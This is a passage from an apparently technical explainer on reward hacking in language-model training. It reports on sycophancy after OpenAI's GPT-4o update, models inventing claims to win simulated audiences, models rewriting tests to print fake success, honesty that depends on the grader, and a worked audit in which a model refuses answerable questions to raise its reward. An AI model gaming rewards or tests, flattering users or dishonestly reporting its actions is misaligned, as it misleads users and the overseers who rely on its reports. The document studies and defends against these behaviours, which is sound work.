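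A factuality score based on checking claims one at a time would miss paltering, because every statement in a misleading answer can be true. In Liang and colleagues' analysis of what users chose to buy, paltering was associated with a loss of 0.49 in their measure of user benefit before RLHF and 0.89 afterwards, when it was the most harmful behavior. The loss associated with unverified claims hardly changed (0.58 before and 0.53 after).

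### Simulated customers, voters and readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated audiences. A Qwen and a Llama model, each with 8 billion parameters, wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o-mini played 20 audience members with different personalities, who compared two messages, explained their reactions and picked one.

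In one of El and Zou's two training methods, the model learned to imitate the messages most of the audience preferred. In the other, text feedback, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. Neither method used reinforcement learning with a numerical reward. El and Zou prompted the models to stay truthful and keep to the supplied material.

The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the untrained model, minus 50 percentage points. GPT-4o identified the false claims.

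| Task and model | Gain in approval | Messages with false claims, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | +0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | +5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | +3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | +7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | +2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims increased in five of the six cases. The largest increase, which the abstract reports as 188.6% more disinformation, was from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. That is too large to dismiss as chance, but the 39.6% increase in Qwen's misleading sales pitches amounts to about four pitches. El and Zou averaged three passes of the judge, which reduces errors in judging but not the variation between training runs.

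Some of the inventions were small. The trained model described a watch case as made of a "soft and flexible silicone material" that its description never mentioned. In a post about a bombing, the model changed the reported death toll from at least 78 to 80.

Llama's social media posts became more accurate while gaining approval, so audience approval doesn't always favour false claims. El and Zou repeated the experiment with audience members described by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of by biographies. On average, approval rose more than in the first experiment on all three tasks, but election disinformation didn't change and false claims on social media rose by only 9.2%. Most of the evidence for a conflict between approval and truth on social media therefore comes from one model.

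Human participants also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to what the simulation predicted. This supports using simulated customers to predict preferences, but it doesn't show that people were responding to false claims, which appeared in fewer than 3% of that model's pitches. El and Zou point out that real users can use outside knowledge and penalize made-up claims, which might reduce the problem.

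### OpenAI's withdrawn update

None of these studies added approval to a separate reward for accuracy. OpenAI did combine user approval with other signals in an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. It released the update on April 24 and 25, 2025. The model then flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

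OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) outlines how the company trains its models with a weighted set of reward signals. These cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written guidelines, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes to memory and fresher data.

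OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal based on them probably amplified the shift. OpenAI doesn't identify the primary signal.

A developer can weaken a reward signal without lowering its weight. Ichihara and colleagues' formula implies that, under GRPO, adding an uncorrelated term reduces how much each existing term contributes to the advantage. OpenAI hasn't said which algorithm or weights it used, so this only illustrates how a signal can be weakened this way.

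OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of its deployment tests tracked sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users, a decision it later called wrong. The trial partly relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data as the new reward signal, so a model trained to earn good ratings could do well in it whether or not its answers had improved.

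OpenAI made several changes afterwards:

- It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process.
- It committed to blocking a release over hallucination, deception, unreliability or personality problems, even when user trials looked good. It had previously used hallucination and deception tests more to track progress than to block releases.
- It promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, to offer some updates to volunteers first, and to publish known limitations with each update.

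These are mostly changes to testing and release. On the reward itself, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the incident, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. This might discourage flattery that users tire of, but it would do less to prevent false statements that users never discover.

The incident concerns sycophancy, and OpenAI's account includes no measurement showing that the update increased factual errors. A flattering answer can be accurate, but sycophancy can reduce factuality when the model agrees with a user who is wrong, such as one who mistakenly doubts a correct answer. According to Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI described the responses as "overly supportive but disingenuous", which is closer to a failure of honesty than of accuracy. The incident is reasonable evidence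 that adding an approval signal can weaken the effect of other signals in a deployed product, but it doesn't show how much accuracy suffers.

### Why products are poor experiments

Even for sycophancy, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the ratings signal contributed, because OpenAI hasn't published its reward terms or their weights. Outsiders also can't calculate which responses the combined reward favoured, or tell whether OpenAI knowingly accepted some loss in one property to improve another.

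The update also bundled several changes. Three changes, such as ratings, memory and fresher data, can be combined in eight ways, but the public saw the model only with all of the changes or none of them. OpenAI reports that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect. Withdrawing the update didn't separate the changes' effects, because it reversed everything at once and OpenAI had already changed the model's standing instructions the night before.

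To isolate the effect of the ratings signal, OpenAI would have to train the same model with and without it, keep everything else fixed, and compare factual errors and sycophancy on the same prompts. Its account doesn't report such a comparison. User complaints, or a higher error rate after some other update, would be even harder to attribute to a reward term, since a change in the data, instructions or mix of questions could have the same effect.

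### Behaviour that depends on beliefs about the grader

A developer with access to its own training checkpoints can run better-controlled tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the safety-testing organization Apollo Research, tested models for reward-seeking, which means that a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. In one example, a model was asked for a random odd number but answered 4 after noticing a stray block of text that said a grader rewarded even numbers.

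Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. A model can exploit a reward through a narrow habit, such as skipping difficult tests, without representing a grader. And a reward-seeking model can behave well, as long as it believes good behaviour earns the reward.

Simply telling a model what the grader wants is a poor test, because the model may distrust the prompt. Højmark and colleagues instead changed the model's beliefs by training it on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers:

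1. They train one copy of the model on documents saying that the grader rewards a feature, such as a particular way of writing loops in code, while another authority, such as the user, prefers its opposite.
2. They train a second copy on documents that reverse the two preferences.
3. They give both copies the same tasks and measure how often each copy uses the feature.
4. The grader gap is the first copy's rate minus the second's.

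If the first copy uses the feature 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. Using two opposed authorities matters because a model trained on documents about a feature may use it more often just from familiarity. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper on the method, suggests using it to study other dispositions that a model might hide or change when it suspects it is being tested.

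To check the measure, the researchers applied it to a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit rewards. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model, so Apollo Research describes it as more than twice as sensitive to the grader's preferences. A second model, which had learned to exploit rewards less thoroughly, changed much less. Because the unmodified model already had a gap of 33 points, a positive gap alone doesn't mark a model as unusual.

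Højmark and colleagues then tested checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run included no safety training. On coding style, the gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints, while the gaps between other authorities stayed close to zero.

The results on honesty are more relevant here. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. In another, it faced negative consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. Swapping these preferences changed the early checkpoint's honesty only slightly but changed the late checkpoint's substantially.

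These tests measured honesty about the model's own actions and records, not how often it invented facts when answering questions. The checkpoints also came from one training run without safety training, so the size of the effect in a released model could be quite different.

Højmark and colleagues relate their result to two Anthropic system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. They say the card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes. They also say the card for Claude Fable 5 reports that the model increasingly tracked whether its environment could be exploited for reward, and that this could affect its behaviour. They describe these as findings about awareness of grading, not direct measurements of reward-seeking. Neither finding connects a hallucination rate to a particular reward term.

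If a model is honest mainly because it believes its grader rewards honesty, it may do well on an honesty test and still be dishonest when it believes only finishing the task counts. A judge that wasn't used in training wouldn't reveal this, because the model's behaviour depends on what it expects any grader to reward.

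## Methods for finding exploitation before, during and after training

No single test catches every exploit, so developers are safer with several different tests, starting with cheap ones that need no training at all.

### Scoring bad answers before training

A developer can find many faults in a reward by writing bad answers by hand and scoring them with it. Suppose a museum's leaflet says that assistance dogs are the only dogs allowed in the galleries, and a visitor asks whether she can bring her pet terrier. The draft reward is the share of the answer's sentences that a checker finds supported by the leaflet, plus 0.2 for correct formatting.

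| Response | Support | Format | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No, the galleries admit only assistance dogs." | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| A sentence about opening hours, copied from the leaflet | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| The right answer plus three true sentences about the café | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| "The leaflet doesn't say." | 1, if the checker accepts it | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| "Yes, all dogs are welcome," neatly formatted | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
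| Nothing | undefined | 0 | depends on the code |

The wrong answer scores badly, but three unhelpful responses tie with the good one. If the checker then rejects even a few good answers, copied sentences earn more on average than good answers do. A useful test therefore compares pairs of responses and requires the good one to score strictly higher. The empty response has no sentences, so its support score is zero divided by zero, and a program that only looks for unsupported sentences might give it full marks.

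In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) ran 28 attacks on their reward before training a Qwen model to reason in Greek when the question was in Greek. The reward had terms for correctness, language, format, finishing within the token limit and obeying instructions about which language to use. Some test responses gave an answer without reasoning, or fluent Greek filler without any calculation. Others listed many numbers so that one might match the correct answer, or hid English text inside a code block.

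The attacks exposed three exploits in the draft reward. In one, fluent filler got the full score, so the researchers began requiring an intermediate value that didn't just restate the answer. They didn't set a minimum length, which would have been simpler, because a policy could reach it with more filler.

They also found that their scorer misread Greek numbers, an error that tests in English would not have revealed. In Greek, seventeen thousand five hundred is written as 17.500, which the scorer read as 17.5. Six of the model's math answers used this notation, and the scorer marked five of them wrong although they were correct.

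A test suite can't catch a reward term whose input never arrives during training, because each test supplies the input itself. In a pilot run, the program called the reward without the field that held the language instruction, so the obedience term was zero for every response. The program didn't crash or give any warning, and the run continued without that term. Kirouane and Petrocheilos therefore made the training program exit at startup if the data contained no language instructions, and check afterwards that the instructions had reached the reward.

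A developer should also record whether the same bad answer earns reward on many prompts. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) uses a verifier that accepts the right answer plus certain planted wrong ones, and varies how many prompts share the same wrong answer while keeping the overall rate of false acceptances fixed. According to the paper's subtitle, sharing wrong answers across prompts "both suppresses and amplifies" reward hacking, so the rate alone doesn't determine how much harm a faulty verifier does.

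Hand-written attacks test only for exploits that somebody has thought of. Short trial runs that train the policy on one reward term at a time, like those Li and colleagues used to choose an anchor, let it search for others.

### Logging each term during training

A single reward curve can be misleading, as a small open experiment shows. The experiment used GRPO to train a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on 100 school math problems, rewarding it only for putting its answer in the requested tags. The share of correctly formatted responses rose from 0.438 to 1.000, while accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.025. Most of this change had happened by step 20, when the formatted share had reached 0.968 and accuracy had dropped to 0.060, so a separate accuracy log would have given the developer a reason to stop by then.

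When the reward gave accuracy a weight of 0.7 and format a weight of 0.3, accuracy rose from 0.258 to 0.325 and format from 0.390 to 0.838. An easy term doesn't always prevent improvement on a hard one, especially when one response can satisfy both, such as a correct answer in tags.

A third run rewarded correct answers only if they were inside the tags. The score rose from 0.100 to 0.270, but formatting accounts for roughly two thirds of the gain. The share of responses with tags rose from 0.417 to 0.890. Dividing the score by this share shows that 24% of tagged answers were correct before training and 30% after. If that rate had stayed at 24%, the extra tags alone would have raised the score to about 0.21. Each run used one random seed, so the smaller differences are uncertain, but the collapse under the format reward is too large to attribute to chance.

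For answers drawn from documents, the log should include each reward term before weighting, answer length, the share of copied words, refusals and irrelevant claims. Any precision score should be logged with the counts used to calculate it. For policies trained on rubrics, the self-internalization gap can also indicate that progress has stalled.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos stored every response with its score on each term, so they could trace a suspicious number to the text that earned it. They also decided in advance to stop a run if any of these things happened:

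- The responses lost their variety.
- Their length exceeded twice its starting value.
- The reward rose while more responses lacked the requested answer line.
- Any single term reached its maximum early.

None of these happened in their main runs. They also trained a control model on the same data with random rewards, because random rewards had produced most of the apparent gain on Qwen models in earlier experiments. The share of responses without the requested answer line fell from 24.1% to 2.5% with the real reward, but only to 22.1% with the random one. This is good evidence that the real reward caused the improvement.

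### Reading the model's activations

A log covers only what the developer chose to measure. Wu and Tang (2026), in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, looked for a more general sign of exploitation in the model's activations. They trained two small models on programming problems and let them rewrite the tests. A program earned 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing all the tests.

At first the models rewrote the tests but still failed them. They went back to trying to solve the problems honestly, rarely succeeded, and then learned to replace the tests with a line that printed a success message. Both models followed this pattern with all five random seeds. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, the cheating returned sooner.

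To detect cheating, one study used pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they described taking a shortcut, such as closing a support ticket without fixing the problem. None of the pairs were about programming. As in Fein and colleagues' correction for reward models, the average difference in activations between the paired sentences gives a direction $d$, and the shortcut score of a response with activations $h$ is $h \cdot d$. Scores rose with the rate of cheating. Directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated tracked that rate less well.

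Their best method standardizes the scores within each GRPO group, giving $z$, and changes the reward $r$ of every response with an above-average score to

$$r' = r\,\big(1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z)\big), \qquad z > 0,$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. GRPO then computes advantages from the changed rewards, so the penalty carries through to them. The table shows how often each trained model cheated when it could edit the tests, and how many problems it solved when it couldn't.

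| Training | Phi 4B, cheated | Solved | Llama 3B, cheated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No access to the tests | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |
| Access, no defence | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Access, direction removed while writing | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Access, penalty with α = 2 | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |

The Phi model's cheating rate was 84.0% at $\alpha = 1$ but 24.9% at $\alpha = 2$, probably because the higher value lowers the reward for cheating further. For a cheating response with a reward of 3.5 and $z = 1$, the new reward is about 0.94 at $\alpha = 1$, which can still be more than a failed honest attempt earns, and −1.6 at $\alpha = 2$, which is less.

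Wu and Tang don't report a false-alarm rate. Their method compares responses within a group, so it can penalize honest responses with above-average scores even when the group contains no cheating. This seems to do little harm, though, because the penalty barely changed the share of problems solved when the models had no access to the tests.

According to the description, the score during training comes from the last token of the prompt. That token's activations are identical for every response to the same prompt, so they couldn't separate cheating from honest work. Presumably the program read activations from the response instead. The results also concern test tampering by models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, and a direction that detects tampering may not detect copying or vague answers.

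### Training an attacker and a detector

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, take their signal from the reward model's activations instead of the policy's. Their method has two stages:

1. A "Hacker" policy learns to earn high rewards from a fixed reward model while avoiding detection. An "Auditor" learns to tell its exploits from good responses.
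2. A new policy trains on the reward multiplied by $A^{\gamma}$, where $A$ is the Auditor's estimated probability that a response is genuine and $\gamma$ sets how severe the reduction is.

Not every high-scoring Hacker response is an exploit, so the researchers use two signs to select training examples. An exploit should score higher than the response people preferred, and the shift in activations from the rejected response to the exploit should be in an unusual direction, unlike the shift from the rejected response to the preferred one.

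On Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary training raised the sycophancy rate from 34.1% to 67.6%, while training with the Auditor kept it to 36.4%. The rate of gaming programming tests reached 56.9% with ordinary training and 18.4% with the Auditor. Helpfulness in the sycophancy test was almost the same under both methods.

The reported false-positive and false-negative rates were 6.8% and 8.6% for sycophancy, 4.4% and 6.8% for excessive length, and 5.6% and 5.2% for test gaming. The results section doesn't define "positive", which could mean either an exploit or a genuine response, so it isn't clear which rates are for missed exploits and which are for false alarms.

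Either way, such rates can produce many false alarms when exploits are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 responses are sycophantic. If "positive" means an exploit, the Auditor catches about 46 of them and wrongly flags about 65 of the 950 genuine responses, so most flagged responses are genuine. This matters less when the Auditor scales the reward, since genuine responses kept about 80% of their reward and exploits kept 5% to 7%, but it would be a nuisance for a developer who reviews flagged responses by hand.

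The detector's error rates imply an AUROC of at least 0.85 on each task, but Beigi and colleagues report an average of 0.82. The error rates and the average AUROC must therefore come from different test sets, and the detector's AUROC on new data may be closer to 0.82.

An Auditor trained on sycophancy also detected excessive length fairly well, and vice versa, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.77. Transfer to or from programming gave only 0.55 to 0.62, not much better than chance. A developer worried about copying would therefore probably need to train an Auditor on copying. Even then, if people really prefer copied answers, the exploit could follow the same direction as genuine preferences. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss such failures.

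### Counting failures that training newly rewards

After training, a developer needs to know whether the reward encouraged the bad responses or the model was already writing them. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, propose the newly rewarded failure rate (NRFR). Let $y$ be the trained model's response to prompt $x$, and $y_0$ the response before reinforcement learning. Then

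$$\mathrm{NRFR} = \Pr\big[\,y \text{ is a failure} \;\big|\; r(x,y) > r(x,y_0)\,\big].$$

The developer compares the NRFR, the failure rate on prompts where the reward rose, with the failure rate over all prompts. Suppose a trained model gives one response to each of 1,000 prompts, and 200 of the responses are failures. The reward rose on 400 of the prompts, and 140 of the responses to those prompts are failures. The NRFR is then 35%, compared with an overall failure rate of 20%, so the reward rose disproportionately on bad responses.

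Yao and colleagues trained models with 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer or refuse questions about images. Their simplest reward scored only the form of the output and strongly favoured refusing. When the smallest model was trained with it, the reward rose while a judge's average rating of the model's responses fell by 0.98 points on a ten-point scale. The judge classified 42.6% of the responses as reward hacking, and the NRFR was even higher.

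They conclude that training created failures, but the formula doesn't quite establish this. It doesn't account for whether the earlier response was also a failure, so a bad response that became slightly better at earning reward still counts. Restricting the measure to prompts where $y_0$ was acceptable would fix this.

Comparing responses prompt by prompt also reveals losses that don't show up in an average. With a better reward, which also checked answers against a reference, the largest model's average rating rose by 0.22, but 26.4% of its responses were worse than before.

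### Independent judges, people and repeated runs

The judge in that study, Qwen3-VL-235B, belongs to the same family as the models it judged, so it may misread the same images. A judge from another family, such as the Gemma judge that Pham and colleagues used for Qwen and Llama models, offers more protection against shared errors. Different families can still share biases, so developers should also use human raters.

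Raters should not know which model wrote an answer, and they need the source documents and enough time to check them. They also need to judge enough answers, because 100 comparisons of two equally good models will still split 60 to 40 or more unevenly about one time in 18.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos also found, as Mendi and Bent had, that a single training run can mislead. They trained one configuration three times with supervised learning, changing only the random seed, and got accuracies of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The range was wider than the effect of any change to the data or method they had been studying. To detect a true difference $\Delta$ at the 5% level with 90% power, when runs have a standard deviation of $s$, a developer needs about

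$$n = 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,s}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs of each version. With their standard deviation of 4.4 points, a difference of 6.3 points requires about 11 runs each and one of 3.2 points about 40. Few developers could afford that. However, the share of reasoning in Greek stayed the same across all three runs, so a developer may need far fewer runs to detect a change in copying or refusals than a small change in accuracy.

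Another easy check is to remeasure the untrained model with the same program. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos did this, 1.1% of responses lacked the requested answer line, instead of the expected 24%. A default setting had turned off the model's reasoning, although the output files were labelled as reasoning runs.

### Confessions

In December 2025, OpenAI published the confessions method, in which the model answers and then writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions. A judge rewards the report only for honesty. This reward doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so admitting a shortcut doesn't reduce the model's reward.

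OpenAI reported that, on tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This is a share of all cases, so the share of violations that went unconfessed must be higher. If the model misbehaved in 20% of cases, it would have failed to confess about 22% of its violations.

Confessions seem better suited to finding deliberate shortcuts than honest mistakes. A model that has misread a document may repeat the error in its confession and report that its answer is supported. A model that copied a passage would also have nothing to confess if no instruction prohibited copying.

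### A worked audit

Suppose a developer trains a model to answer questions from supplied documents. The reward is the share of the answer's sentences that the documents support, plus 0.2 times a citation score and 0.1 times a format score. The test set has 1,000 questions, and the documents answer 600 of them. The figures in this example are invented.

| Measure | Before | Step 200 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
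| Total reward | 1.09 | 1.19 | 1.25 |
| Support, training checker | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Citation score | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Format score | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Support, judge from another family | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Copied words | 31% | 33% | 32% |
| Words per answer, excluding refusals | 82 | 79 | 78 |
| All refusals | 22% | 28% | 38% |
| Accuracy on answerable questions it attempted | 68% | 75% | 76% |
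| **Refusals on answerable questions** | **3%** | **7%** | **22%** |

Every reward term rises, and the independent judge also rates support higher. The policy isn't copying more or writing much less. Taken alone, the rise in refusals could be sensible caution, because the model declines 38% of the questions, slightly fewer than the 40% that the documents don't answer.

The exploit appears in the last row, where the policy's refusals of answerable questions rise from 18 of 600 before training to 132 by step 400. The accuracy figure doesn't reflect this because it excludes refusals. Multiplying accuracy by the share of questions attempted gives the share of answerable questions answered correctly, which rose from about 66% to 70% by step 200, then fell to 59%.

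Training had therefore been useful up to about step 200, and the developer could return to the model saved at that point. Before training further, the developer should score the response "The documents don't say" on a few questions that the documents do answer. If the checker gives that response full marks, the reward needs a term that depends on whether the documents contain the answer. The developer could have found the same fault before training by including this response among the hand-written attacks.

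### When a measure becomes part of the reward

A developer who finds a measure that reveals exploitation may want to add it to the reward. This can fix the immediate problem, but it also rewards the policy for exploiting the new measure. Wang and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable when it becomes a target. Strong optimization pushes the policy toward unusual responses on which nobody has tested the measure.

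A measure can also become less informative even if the score it gives any particular answer stays the same. Suppose a score is the sum of an answer's quality and an unrelated bonus for copying. Among the untrained model's answers, quality has a standard deviation of 10 and the bonus has one of 3, so the score correlates with quality at 0.96. If training reduces the standard deviation of quality to 2 and raises that of the bonus to 6, the correlation falls to 0.32.

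How quickly this happens seems to depend on how easily the policy can satisfy the measure without doing what it is meant to reward. Yao and colleagues added a keyword check to their reward, meant to ensure that responses used evidence from the image. The rate of reward hacking rose by 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points at every model size, probably because a response could pass the check by naming objects. On questions about charts, where a model judged the evidence instead, the rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. This is weak evidence that a better check solves the problem, because the task changed along with the check, and the same judge supplied part of the reward and graded the results.

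The activation penalty and the Auditor both remained useful as rewards, at least within the runs that tested them. Wu and Tang measured cheating by whether the model rewrote the tests, so they could tell that the policy cheated less and hadn't merely learned to lower its shortcut score. They found that the shortcut direction stayed nearly the same after ordinary training, both with and without access to the tests, but they don't report whether it did after training with the penalty. A developer therefore can't assume that the score would still detect the remaining cheating.

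A developer who adds a measure to the reward should keep another measure out of it. Even a judge outside the reward loses some independence if the developer uses it to choose the final model. If 20 versions are equally good and the judge's scores have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will overstate that version's quality by about 3.7 points on average. Scoring the chosen version once on a new set of questions removes this bias.
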